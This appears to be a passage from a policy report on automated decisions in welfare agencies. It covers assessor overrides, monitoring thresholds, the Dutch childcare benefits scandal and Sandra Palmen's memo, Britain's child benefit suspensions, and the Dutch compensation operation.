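The government had a serious objection to the Senate's bill. Senator Anita Green argued for Labor that an unfettered discretion to override results would risk undermining fairness and slowing access to care. Part of that risk comes from the queue for funding. By mid-2026, people classed as urgent received funding within a month, while those of medium priority waited five to six months. If the number of places is fixed, moving one person up makes somebody else wait longer, and the assessor will have met only the person who moved up.

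Experts also disagree with one another, and formulas often beat them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues compared experts with formulas across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. The finding has held up well, but it applies less directly to home care. Researchers can check a prediction against what happened later, but no later event shows how many hours of help a person should have had.

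Human overrides can bring prejudice back into decisions. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation based on a risk score. The judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' discretion reduced racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the tool alone would have sent Black children's cases for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Because discretion can either increase or reduce disparities, an agency has to measure the effect of its own staff's decisions.

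If Australian assessors overrode the result to give more support in 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, at an average cost of A$10,000 each, the total cost would be A$100 million. The Inspector-General puts the annual public cost of residential care at about A$123,000 a person and of support at home at about A$30,000. On those figures, the savings would cover the cost of the overrides if about 1,075 of the 10,000 people stayed out of residential care for a year as a result. The number needed would be higher in practice, because people in residential care tend to be frailer and would cost more than the average to support at home.

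The power to override a bad tool can also become an excuse for not fixing it. Yesil Science makes this point about the Australian case, and it is close to Green's worry about legitimising faulty systems. If assessors only correct a recurring mistake case by case, each new applicant still depends on having an assessor who notices it.

### Recorded reasons and sampled review

Most of these objections are to discretion that nobody checks. An agency can require assessors to record what the tool got wrong and what evidence supports a different result. A note such as "The tool counts the daughter as a carer, but she moved to Perth in May" gives a colleague something to verify, while "Client needs more help" does not. If many assessors record the same reason, the agency can correct the rule for all applicants, including those whose assessors did not report the problem. Australia's software already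 prompts assessors for a reason and the department already monitors overrides, so the department would mainly have to change what it uses the information for.

A second assessor should then review a random sample of the overrides without knowing what the first one decided. The agency can also compare how often each assessor overrides results, and for which applicants. An assessor who overrides 30% of results when colleagues with similar applicants override 5% may be careless, or may be the only one reading the files properly. A manager would have to look at the cases to find out. Comparing override rates across applicants' ethnic groups would reveal a pattern like the one in Kentucky.

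The sample has to include results that the assessors accepted. Otherwise the agency will find unnecessary overrides but not the errors that assessors let through, and will probably conclude that assessors override too much.

Sampling could also provide the figure missing from the Ombudsman's investigation. Suppose two assessors independently judged 400 randomly chosen applicants without seeing the tool's result, and the tool differed from the first assessor in 15% of cases. If the two assessors also differed from each other in 15% of cases, the tool would be as consistent with an expert as another expert is. If they differed from each other in only 5%, the tool would have a problem beyond ordinary disagreement between experts, and the cases where both assessors disagreed with it would be the first to examine. At two hours per assessment, the exercise would take 1,600 hours, or about one assessor's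 working year.

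## Monitoring for harm and acting on warnings

Rechecking 400 cases shows how often a system was wrong in one period, but the result goes out of date when the law, the caseload or another agency's database changes. An agency needs figures it can follow from month to month, and it needs to hear from people who notice problems the figures miss. Several people inside and outside the Dutch benefits office had noticed such problems years before the scandal broke.

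### Six figures to watch

The thresholds below are invented for the Childcare Payments Agency. A real agency would work out its own from its normal figures, before launch.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Pause if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of objections upheld | Decisions that fail when someone looks again | Errors against people who never object | It reaches 35% in a quarter with at least 60 objections |
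| Override rate | Reviewers who have stopped checking the model's flags | Whether the overrides are right | Caseworkers reject fewer than 65% of flags in a month, when about 80% are wrong |
| Time to correction | How long families go without money | Errors nobody has found | Ten entitled households are still unpaid when the next payment is due |
| Debts by group | A burden that falls mainly on one group | Whether mistakes explain it | One group is twice as likely to get a debt, and nobody can explain why from the files |
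| Complaints | New kinds of harm, in people's own words | How common the harm is | Three unrelated households report the same serious fault |
| People who stop claiming | Entitled people who may have given up | Their reasons | Checked households leave at twice the rate of unchecked ones |

The share of objections an agency upholds can be a misleading measure of its error rate. Suppose caseworkers cut 1,000 payments, 100 parents object, and the agency upholds 40 of the objections. If a random recheck suggests that 10% of the other 900 decisions were also wrong, there were about 130 errors in total. The 40% rate is then about three times the estimated error rate of 13%, yet the objections uncovered less than a third of the errors. An agency could also bring the rate down to zero by rejecting every objection, so someone other than the original decision-maker has to judge them.

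The average time to correction can be misleading for a different reason, which is that it may leave out open cases. If staff correct 90 errors in ten days each and leave ten more unresolved for two years, the average for finished cases is still ten days. The agency should count from the day payments stopped and include cases that are still open.

Comparing debts across groups also requires some care. Poorer families get larger allowances, so their debts will tend to be larger even if the agency treats everyone alike.

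People who stop claiming benefits rarely complain. Some have moved or earn more, and some were committing fraud and left because they were checked. The agency's random checks can help separate these groups from honest households that left because of a check. Suppose 80 of 1,000 randomly checked households leave within three months, compared with 3% of unchecked households. About 30 of the 80 would have left anyway, so the check led about 50 to leave. If only about 20 of the 1,000 were committing fraud, at least 30 or so honest households seem to have left because of the check. Staff could phone the households that left to ask why.

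Small numbers of objections will cause false alarms. If staff receive 20 objections a month and normally uphold a fifth, chance alone will push the share upheld to 35% or more about once a year. With 60 objections in a quarter, that would happen less than once in a hundred quarters. But harm could continue for three months while staff wait for the quarterly figure, so someone should at least read the files when a monthly figure is high.

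A pause should stop new cuts and demands for repayment while staff look for the cause. Payments must continue, because switching off the payment software would cause the harm the pause is meant to prevent. *Statement 11* of the Australian government's AI guidance similarly asks agencies to design systems that log the harms they detect and can disengage safely.

Managers also need to commit to the thresholds before they know which project a pause will delay. Kroll and colleagues describe how reliability engineers at large internet companies agree with management in advance how much failure is acceptable. If a service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Managers can often overrule the engineers, but the companies deliberately make this difficult and require a review afterwards. An internet company has its own reasons to keep to the limit, since failures cost it money, but a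 benefit agency may save money by failing people. It may therefore need a minister or a regulator to enforce the limit.

### Savings that hide harm

Some harms and failures would look like improvements in an efficiency report. If the agency's software had stopped payments to the 490 innocent families who missed its deadline, spending would have fallen by €245,000 that month. Spending also falls when people give up benefits they are entitled to, and a caseworker who reads half of each file can close twice as many.

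The agency can reduce the distortion by counting a saving only after the deadline for objections has passed and a random recheck has supported the decision. It should also subtract whatever it later pays back. Under the Dutch target of €25 million a year, managers had little reason to look for decisions that should be reversed.

In TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), the researcher Jeroen Delfos says that safety tends to give way to efficiency as long as no accidents occur. In aviation, a crash puts a stop to this, but benefit agencies harm one household at a time, so efficiency can take priority over safety for years.

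### Sandra Palmen's memo

In September 2016 Sandra Palmen became the first specialist coordinator at the Dutch benefits office, responsible for building up its professional expertise. The operational teams had almost no specialists. A manager asked her to look into CAF 11, the group investigation of parents who used one childminding agency. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled against the office in one of these cases, and Palmen wrote down her advice two days later.

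She wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly. It had stopped the allowances of about 300 people on the wrong legal ground and failed to act on objections for two years. She advised the managers to accept the parents' complaint, offer compensation and rethink their procedures.

PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), an investigation commissioned by the finance ministry, found that the memo went to the director of the benefits office and the four other members of the management team. One of them wrote back in alarm that this would become a very big matter. The same manager suggested changing a sentence in which Palmen said that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. A colleague replaced the sentence with a milder one.

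The managers discussed the memo briefly at an away day on 14 March and started two pieces of work. One group revised the procedures for such investigations, finishing in June 2018. Another negotiated with a lawyer who represented some of the parents but failed to reach an agreement, and the parents did not get the compensation that Palmen had recommended.

The director did not pass the memo to the head of the Tax Administration, preferring to wait for the national ombudsman's findings. PwC found no sign that the memo left the benefits office before June 2019.

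The memo was also hard to find. It had no date, author or addressee, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary for filing. Auditors who searched the office's shared drive in 2018 missed it because they looked at file and folder names rather than contents. In 2020 Palmen sent it to the official who was collecting documents for the parliamentary inquiry. The official left it out because the inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone more senior, and the managers had not passed the memo up to that level.

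Members of parliament then found the memo mentioned in a draft briefing and asked for a copy. State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen conceded in the letter releasing it, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), that critical signals from staff had received attention far too late. The government later agreed in answers to the Tweede Kamer that following Palmen's advice would have prevented a great deal of misery.

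In the memo, Palmen criticised how the office had treated the parents, but still thought it had a strong case against the childminding agency. In May 2019 a team leader reviewed the file, which someone could have done in 2017, and concluded that the original investigation had not justified the parents' treatment.

A working system for handling warnings would have given the memo a date, a reference number and a person responsible for it, and sent a copy to a senior lawyer outside the benefits office. The managers would have had perhaps four weeks to accept or reject each recommendation in writing. Forced collection from the 300 parents would have stopped while they decided.

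### The warnings from outside

The parents' lawyer saw the pattern before Palmen did. By November 2016 the lawyer had complained to the national ombudsman that decisions on seven objections from three clients were overdue, and that many other parents had the same problem. The benefits office had all the objections in its own files. It needed a rule that when decisions on several objections involving one childminding agency were overdue, those objections went to someone outside the team that had stopped the payments.

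The ombudsman opened an investigation and asked the office for its work instructions. Palmen found no evidence that any existed, which was itself a warning. In August 2017 the ombudsman reported on 232 families. According to PwC, the report's main criticisms were that the office had given too little weight to the citizen's point of view, had acted unfairly when it ended the allowances, and had handled objections too slowly.

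The benefits office received the report under embargo, and staff of the head of the Tax Administration helped prepare the response. The office reopened talks with the lawyer, but these broke down in September, again over the documents parents would have to supply. It had already changed its practice in mid-2016, and now stopped allowances only after asking for evidence and finding no entitlement. The change helped future claimants, but the families in the report had to wait until late 2019 for compensation. A proper follow-up would have tracked how many of the 232 had received their money and stayed open until everyone entitled to it had been paid.

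Members of parliament questioned the government in July 2017. State Secretary Eric Wiebes gave a reassuring answer in September, six months after Palmen's memo, which apparently never reached him. Whoever drafts such an answer should have to consult the specialists who worked on the file and attach any advice that contradicts the answer.

Journalists met a similar obstacle. In July 2019 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked for all memos to the political leadership about these group investigations. The ministry left Palmen's memo out of its reply in November, arguably correctly, because the memo had not gone to the political leadership. But officials at the ministry had known about it since June, when one of them asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the document system. The official told PwC that this was to keep the reconstruction of the memo's path clean. A register of serious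 internal warnings, listed by subject, would have let the journalists ask for the memo without guessing who had read it.

### Why staff keep quiet

*Safety culture* means the shared habits that determine whether people raise problems and whether anyone acts on them. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 12 professionals from ten Dutch public bodies. Half worked for organisations that used machine learning and half for agencies that supervised its use. The researchers asked broad questions about risks and ways to reduce them, then compared the answers with system safety theory.

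All the interviewees thought an organisation's culture affected safety. One described a mistake that had led to a heavy political reaction and was still making it hard to develop algorithms openly four years later. The same person said those who tried hard to be transparent were punished most. Several disliked checklists because "people stop thinking", as one supervisor put it, and concentrate on ticking the boxes.

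Four ideas from system safety were largely missing from the interviews: explicit safety constraints, wider social causes as part of the design, a control structure, and the drift toward higher risk. Their absence is weaker evidence than the complaints about blame, because the interviewees were not safety engineers and the researchers had not asked them about these ideas directly. Twelve interviews are also too few to show how common the fear of blame is. But the accounts fit what Dobbe told TU Delft about the Tax Administration, where he thought a culture of fear and blame was still adding to the parents' distress after the scandal became public.

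Fear can affect an organization's risk estimates as well as its staff. Kroll and colleagues recount that an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. Its risk department then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

Problems often persist without anyone hiding them, because they have come to seem normal. Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. An organisation accepts a fault because nothing terrible has happened yet, and each uneventful month makes it look safer. A week's delay in handling an objection bothers staff at first, but by the time delays reach two years, they may think of the backlog as part of the job. One of Delfos and colleagues' interviewees described the attitude: "It has been working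 for years, so why should I criticize?"

Reports of near misses can interrupt this. Suppose a caseworker at the Childcare Payments Agency is about to stop a payment and happens to find the parent's documents in the scanning queue. The family loses nothing and never complains, so the incident affects none of the six indicators. If the caseworker reports it, someone can check how many other parents' documents are in the queue.

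Dobbe gives three common reasons people don't use reporting systems: the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that someone will use the report against them or a colleague. The agency could therefore keep the form to a few lines, tell caseworkers within two weeks what it has done about their reports, and send the reports to a unit outside their line of management. Managers should not use the reports in appraisals. Staff who get no answer need a protected route to an outside body.

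Protecting a person from retaliation is not enough if they have no influence. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate changed little when the group saw the role as a formality. Palmen had real expertise, but around the start of 2017, before she wrote the memo, the managers decided that she would not report directly to one of them. She disagreed with the decision and left in May, partly because of it.

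### Investigating one decision

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating an accident or other loss after it happens, whereas STPA is used to find hazards in advance. Investigators collect the facts and draw the control structure as it worked at the time. They ask what each person or group did, what they knew, and why their decisions made sense to them. Finally, they look for weaknesses that affected several parts of the structure, and they change the controls.

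The third question guards against hindsight bias. Once people know how a case ended, they tend to see what an official did wrong and overlook what seemed logical in the circumstances.

In spring 2017, the parents' lawyer wanted one settlement for all the clients, with damages. The group negotiating with the lawyer offered to recalculate each parent's allowance, but only for parents who could prove their entitlement with documents.

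| Why the decision made sense | What was missing | Change to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| A manager thought a recalculation could give parents more than a settlement, which would also end their right to appeal | Attention to what had happened to documents parents had already sent, which the office had left lying or disputed | If the office stopped a payment unlawfully, it has to prove that the parent was not entitled |
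| The group believed the law left no room for a collective deal | A route to someone who could create that room | A group that lacks the power to settle refers the case to the minister within a month |
| Officials still assumed there had been signs of fraud | A fresh review of the investigation | Someone from another department rereads the file before talks begin |
| The other managers had handed the matter to a colleague | Minutes of the group's meetings and regular reports | The group reports each month how many families it has paid |

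Replacing the group's members would not have changed any entry in the middle column, because their successors would have had the same view of the law, the same file and nobody to refer the case to.

The explanations in the first column come largely from interviews held four years later with people who had reputations to protect, so investigators have to test them against documents from the time. For example, the managers' minutes of 28 March 2017 recorded many instances of carelessness in the CAF 11 files. The managers therefore knew that the office had made mistakes, and a full analysis would have to explain why they still expected the parents to supply the proof.

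### Learning and blame

Blame makes such investigations harder. People who expect punishment have good reason to say little, and dismissing one official may convince everyone that the problem is solved. PwC's investigation benefited from partial protection for staff. The ministry told them it would not use the results in disciplinary proceedings unless there was intent or a suspected crime, and PwC left out most names. PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers, though one manager from 2017 refused.

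The parents have a strong argument for holding individuals responsible. Someone decided to take their money, and blaming "the system" is convenient for people who had the power to stop it. Apart from the ministers, the only person PwC named was Palmen, who had given the warning. Ministers also have to answer to parliament personally, regardless of what safety engineers think of blame. And some misconduct is deliberate. Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two Robodebt officials had intentionally misled others, which better forms would not have prevented.

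Dobbe draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker for a compromise known as *just culture*. The organisation decides in advance how it will judge risky acts and who will judge them. It keeps this process separate from performance reviews, involves people who know the work, and allows appeals.

A benefit agency could decide whom to punish based on their honesty and power. Caseworkers who report their own mistakes or who applied a bad rule they couldn't change should be safe from punishment, but anyone who conceals a warning or misleads parliament should not. Directors and ministers bear more responsibility because they can change the rules. The agency can publish their names and what each of them knew without exposing the caseworkers who talked to the investigators.

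## Correcting wrong decisions and compensating people

People harmed by a failure need their money back, no matter who is to blame. *Redress* means correcting a wrong decision and compensating the person for its consequences. Compensation is usually much harder. A caseworker can restart a payment in an afternoon, but the Dutch state is still working out what it owes the parents in the childcare benefits scandal, almost six years after the cabinet resigned. Errors cost the least to put right when an agency catches them before the family has missed the rent, so redress starts with the letter that warns the family about the decision.

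### A letter that someone can answer

The Childcare Payments Agency might write: "Your entitlement is under review. Please supply documentation within 21 days." A parent can't tell from this message what is wrong or which document would resolve the problem.

A better letter would give the parent the figures: "You reported childcare costs of €10,000. Your childcare centre reported €9,100. If the centre is right, we have paid you €810 too much. We will keep paying you while we check." The parent may then see that the centre left out December, and can send the invoice. Whatever explanation the law requires, a reason is useful only if the person can check it. Nobody could reply to "Your claim received a risk score of 0.83", even if it were true.

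The letter also has to say how to object and by when. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Bezwaar maanden te laat, toch winst tegen Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) reports that a Dutch mother objected months too late to a reassessment of her childcare allowance. The benefits office rejected her objection as late, but a court made the office consider it because the office's letter had left out the office's own rules. The office also had to pay €1,922. Few people who receive a defective letter will go to court over it.

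### Stop or keep paying?

The agency's model flags 4,900 innocent households and 1,200 guilty ones. Suppose €400 of each household's monthly €500 is in dispute, and a review takes five months. If the agency withholds the €400 from everyone it flags, it keeps €9.8 million from people entitled to it. If it instead pays everyone in full until the review ends, the guilty households receive €2.4 million they aren't entitled to. The agency will recover some of that money, so it will lose less than €2.4 million.

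Whether to stop payments to flagged families depends on how often the flags are right. If *p* is the share of correct flags, then for every euro that stopping saves, it withholds (1 − *p*)/*p* euros from entitled families. Here that comes to about €4.10. Stopping makes sense only if losing a euro of public money is more than four times as bad as leaving an entitled family a euro short. Most people would probably consider the family's loss worse, because a ministry can wait for its money more easily than a family with rent to pay.

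The answer is different when the evidence is better. Suppose the agency finds forty claims paid into one bank account, and 95% of such cases are fraudulent. Stopping the payments would withhold only about five cents from entitled people for each euro of fraud it prevents. The agency could reasonably stop them at once, provided that it offers entitled claimants a quick way to prove who they are.

Continued payment has a drawback for honest people too. A parent who misunderstood a rule and turns out not to qualify will owe €2,000 after five months, which is how the Dutch system of advances got families into trouble. The agency can reduce this risk by telling parents how much they might have to repay and letting them choose a smaller payment. Continued payments also need an end date, or a fraudster could keep collecting money by never answering the agency.

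Shortening reviews to one month would cut both amounts, the €9.8 million to €1.96 million and the €2.4 million to €480,000. Carefully reviewing all the flagged households takes about three caseworkers, who cost €180,000 a year, so hiring three more would cost far less than either saving.

### Britain's missing return journeys

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped people's child benefit before asking them whether they had emigrated. The benefit normally ends if a family moves abroad, but continues during trips of up to eight weeks. In 2025 the government began comparing claims with Home Office travel records to find people who had emigrated. It had already stopped about 2,600 claims in a pilot, and expected to save £350 million over five years.

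In the autumn HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 families. It had treated a missing record of a return as evidence that the family had stayed abroad. The Guardian and the Northern Irish investigative site The Detail soon found parents who had only been on holiday. Some had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. Travellers from Ireland to the United Kingdom don't pass through routine immigration control, so the Home Office often had a record of the departure but none of the return. Other parents had booked a flight and never boarded it.

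Payroll records could have caught many of these errors, because a parent on a British payroll has probably not emigrated. HMRC had checked them in the pilot but dropped that step when it expanded the scheme. After the press reports, it apologised, reviewed the suspended cases and restored the payroll check. It also said it would give people a month to reply before stopping their payments.

That month costs very little. Child benefit for one child was £26.05 a week, so paying 23,500 one-child families for four more weeks would have cost about £2.4 million, even if all of them had emigrated. The government expected to save £70 million a year, so it could have asked families first and kept nearly all of the saving.

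### Limits on recovery

When a household really has been overpaid, the agency still has to decide how quickly to recover the money. In April 2025 Britain lowered the usual cap on debt deductions from Universal Credit from 25% to 15% of the standard allowance. For a claimant with a £400 allowance, this cuts the maximum monthly deduction from £100 to £60. The claimant keeps £40 more each month, but a £1,200 debt takes 20 months to repay instead of 12.

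The cap should apply to a household's total repayments rather than to each debt, and someone has to be able to see that total. Otherwise, three agencies that each take 15% at the same time leave the household with 55% of its allowance. Agencies should also write off whatever remains after a set date, because a family that can spare only €50 a month might otherwise be paying for decades.

### How a wrong record spreads

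Peeters and Widlak developed their idea of the digital cage in a 2018 study of the Dutch civil registry, in which municipalities record where everyone lives. Benefit agencies, the tax administration and many other bodies rely on its data. If a municipality wrongly records that someone has left their address, officials at each of those bodies will see the same error and may act on it, but none of them has the authority to change the record.

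Suppose a municipality confuses a mother with a former tenant of the same surname, and on 3 March records her as having moved abroad. The change reaches the Childcare Payments Agency, the housing benefit office and her health insurer overnight. The first two stop paying her, and the insurer cancels her cover. On 10 April she goes to the town hall with her passport, and a clerk registers her again with effect from that day.

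The registry now has the right address, but it also shows her as living abroad for five weeks. The Childcare Payments Agency pays her from 10 April and refuses the arrears. The housing office had already paid for all of March, so it demands most of that month's money back. The insurer wants her to apply as a new customer. She has three disputes, and each organisation has correctly applied its own rules to the registry data.

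The clerk corrected one record, but somebody also had to correct the dates, other organisations' copies, and the decisions based on those copies. Enbergs found the same weakness in the Dutch benefits system, where the organisation was broadly unable to identify a harmful state, control it or recover from it. The proposed remedy is to write down the assumptions the system's safety depends on and keep checking them while the system runs. One such assumption might be that every organisation that received the wrong address has also received the right one.

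Assuming that every organisation will correct its copy of a wrong record is demanding. If six organisations hold a copy and each has a 95% chance of correcting it properly, all six would do so only 74% of the time. About one family in four would still have a wrong record somewhere, and wouldn't know which organisation had it.

A family in this position needs one official who can get the error corrected everywhere. That official should have the power to order corrections rather than a password to every database. This would be safer, because one careless or dishonest person with access to everything could do enormous damage, and the insurer may know something that the municipality doesn't. The official would look up who had received the record, order each of them to correct it from 3 March and undo anything they had based on it, and keep the case open until all had confirmed. An organisation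 that disagreed would have to produce evidence within, say, five working days, and restore the payment or cover in the meantime.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government first tried to compensate parents by calculating what each had lost. Under its formula, parents would get back the allowance that the benefits office had wrongly reclaimed, plus 25% for financial damage and €500 for each half-year of distress. A parent who had lost €9,000 and waited five years would receive €16,250, plus some smaller items. Officials had to reconstruct years of badly kept files, and by late 2020 they had finished only a small fraction of them.

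In December 2020, as public anger grew, the cabinet promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 after a light check. This added €13,750 for the parent in the example. The government later cancelled victims' debts to public bodies, took over many of their private debts and paid their children between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age. Municipalities offered help with housing, work, health and family problems.

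Nearly 70,000 parents applied before registration closed at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. It set aside €500 million in early 2020, but two years later it expected to spend more than €5 billion, and the estimate kept rising. Paying 40,000 victims the guaranteed €30,000 accounts for only about €1.2 billion of this, so most of the money goes on debts, further damages, support and administration.

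Every applicant could also ask for a full individual assessment of their file. Officials had nearly finished these assessments by the end of 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the government's progress report to parliament. They have now moved on to parents who say that their actual damage, such as the loss of a business, a home or their health, was greater than the sum they received.

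### Four routes to further damages

The state secretary in charge is Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo on the CAF 11 parents. She aims to make an offer by the end of 2027 to every parent entitled to further damages. Parents can get an offer in four ways.

| Route | How it sets the amount | What parents could expect in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien | The parent tells their story to a "listening writer", and the foundation values the damage from it | About three months to an offer, after a queue in some regions |
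| MijnHerstel, the government's online desk | The parent states which kinds of damage they suffered | An offer in as little as a month |
| Commissie Werkelijke Schade | A committee assesses the actual damage | No general estimate of the time |
| Individual damage calculation, added in late September | An exact calculation replaces the fixed amounts | Arrangements still unclear |

The finance ministry had hoped that parents would choose the quick online desk. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five chose the foundation instead, although both routes apply the same principles. Officials had refused to believe these parents for years, and some parents may want to be heard even if it takes longer.

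In September 2026, the foundation was closing about 300 cases a month but needed to close at least 675. Over the fifteen months to the end of 2027, the lower rate would produce 4,500 offers and the higher one about 10,100. Another thousand parents had registered with the foundation but taken no further step. Some lawyers also delayed cases because they were handling so many at once.

Palmen appointed a taskforce to speed up the handling of parents' cases, and warned that its measures could require more from parents and their lawyers. A letter to parliament on 12 October (*Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 1848.nl, 2026) named two bottlenecks, the damage claims and the objections to the earlier individual assessments. Two days later, members of parliament complained that they still saw no concrete action. One proposed sorting the parents into categories, and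 another wanted simpler cases handled sooner. Palmen answered that this was already happening.

By then the government expected to miss its target. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. The foundation was so short of listening writers that Palmen invited people in the public gallery to volunteer.

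A bill sent to parliament the same month sets out steps and deadlines for the municipalities' help, keeps that help available until at least 2030, and gives parents who live abroad the same terms as those in the Netherlands, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026). Parents would have to ask for help by 31 August 2027, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Toeslagenaffaire* (2026). A closing date lets municipalities plan their staffing, but people who have learned not to open official letters may miss it, and they are likely to be among those who most need the help.

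### A deadline that nobody believes

When the Council of State ruled on the delays on 2 December 2026, about 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision on their actual damage. By mid-August the benefits office had begun work on only 2,770 of the applications. It could not tell the judges how long an application generally takes to process.

Dutch law lets a court set a new deadline for a late decision and add a daily penalty if the agency misses it. In the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen* (2026), the court explains that it had no basis for choosing a realistic deadline, so it used the statutory two weeks, which it knew to be unrealistic. It also set the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027. Penalties are meant to make the government decide faster, but the judges were certain that one would not do so here and thought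 it would even be counterproductive.

A lower court had disagreed and set its own deadlines and penalties, worried that parents would otherwise have no effective legal protection. The Council of State acknowledged that this concern was justified, which is why its own ruling is temporary. If all 16,000 parents collected the €15,000 maximum for late decisions on objections, the government would pay €240 million, none of which would go to training listening writers. But a parent who wins such a case now gets a deadline that the court itself expects the office to miss. It would have been better to prevent this earlier, when the government promised individual damages without knowing how many staff it would need to assess them.

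### What the fast payment cost

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received €30,000 in compensation from the finance ministry were not really victims. It based this on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. That would mean that almost half of the recognised parents didn't qualify, and that they received at least €600 million in total. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the findings. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the ministry will not ask for the money back.

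Some payments were far larger. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reports that one family received almost €700,000 and that a court later found, "with the knowledge of today", that the family had not been a victim of the scandal.

The fast payment may still have been right despite these figures. If avoiding payments to people with no claim means making ruined families wait for years, the argument for paying quickly is the same as the argument for continuing a benefit during a review. Reclaiming the money now would repeat the original harm, because many of these parents will have spent it in good faith.

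More seriously, each parent whom the light check let through could take up time at every later stage, because recognition as a victim opened the way to debt relief, municipal help and a claim for further damages. According to Hart van Nederland, this delayed help for real victims. The government could have made a quick payment after a light check, then reviewed the file properly before offering anything further. It would have had to explain this clearly at the start, since it would be cruel to tell people that they are victims and later that they aren't.

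### Who has to prove the damage

People can receive a fixed sum without proving anything. Those who want more usually have to show what they lost and that the state caused it, which is difficult when the damage is an illness or a divorce.

Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, from Nijverdal, had to repay tens of thousands of euros after officials wrongly labelled them as fraudsters. A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully. Three years later, independent research concluded that the scandal had psychologically harmed them and their children, as Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports. Their lawyer says this is the first time anyone has established such a link in civil proceedings. The family was still fighting over the amount of compensation.

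Sometimes the state holds the only evidence. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State considered the case of a woman who believed that the benefits office had labelled her with "intent or gross negligence", which barred parents from affordable payment plans. Parents who wrongly received the label can claim a separate payment. The office replied that its systems showed no sign of the label. She could not check this, because the label could be in any of several systems.

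The court asked staff to come to the hearing and demonstrate how they search. In Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026), it sets out what the office must now hand over:

- If the office refused the parent a personal payment plan or a debt settlement for some other reason, it must supply the documents that show the reason.
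- If nobody seems to have asked for a plan but the parent repaid under the standard scheme, it must supply the documents about that scheme.
- If it finds nothing at all, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to whatever the parent has said about missing information.

The office doesn't have to release the whole collection file, but it must investigate and decide again within ten weeks. The last of these duties is the most useful for people caught in a digital cage, because "we found nothing" means little to them unless they know where the official looked.

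The other ruling published that day concerned the children of a victim. The benefits office had reclaimed large sums from their mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, taking some of the money from her housing, healthcare and child allowances. The state accepted that it was liable to the mother but argued that the children had already received their fixed payment and had no further claim.

The district court in The Hague agreed with part of this. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the rules the state broke protect the parent who applies for the allowance, so breaking them doesn't automatically make the state liable to anyone else. But the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to weigh the interests of any child their decisions affect. The court found that the state could have foreseen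 what eight years of recoveries would do to a family that depended on that income. It described a snowball effect, in which each recovery made the next one harder to bear. It held the state liable for breaching an unwritten duty of care towards the children.

A limit on the household's total repayments would have stopped that snowball early. The ruling does not cover every child in the scandal, and the court stressed how exceptional the case was. The court did not yet have enough information to set an amount, and urged both sides to settle. On 3 December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about both rulings to the state secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other families bring similar cases, the courts will have to decide how many years of hardship and how much money make a case exceptional. The fixed payments to children were partly meant to avoid such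 disputes.

Debts can be just as hard to fit into a standard scheme. One father owed €115,129.53 in child maintenance, almost four times the standard payment. A lower court ordered the state to take over €12,361.53 of it, but the Council of State then ordered it to take over the whole debt, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *De Staat moet de kinderalimentatieschuld van een toeslagengedupeerde volledig overnemen* (2026).

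### Children who went into care

Compensation cannot restore the years that families spent apart from their children. More than 2,000 children from affected families went into care. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 for 2015 to 2020. The government had promised to review the children's files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported on 10 September that the government would not do so for the time being. The report included an interview with a couple whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family.

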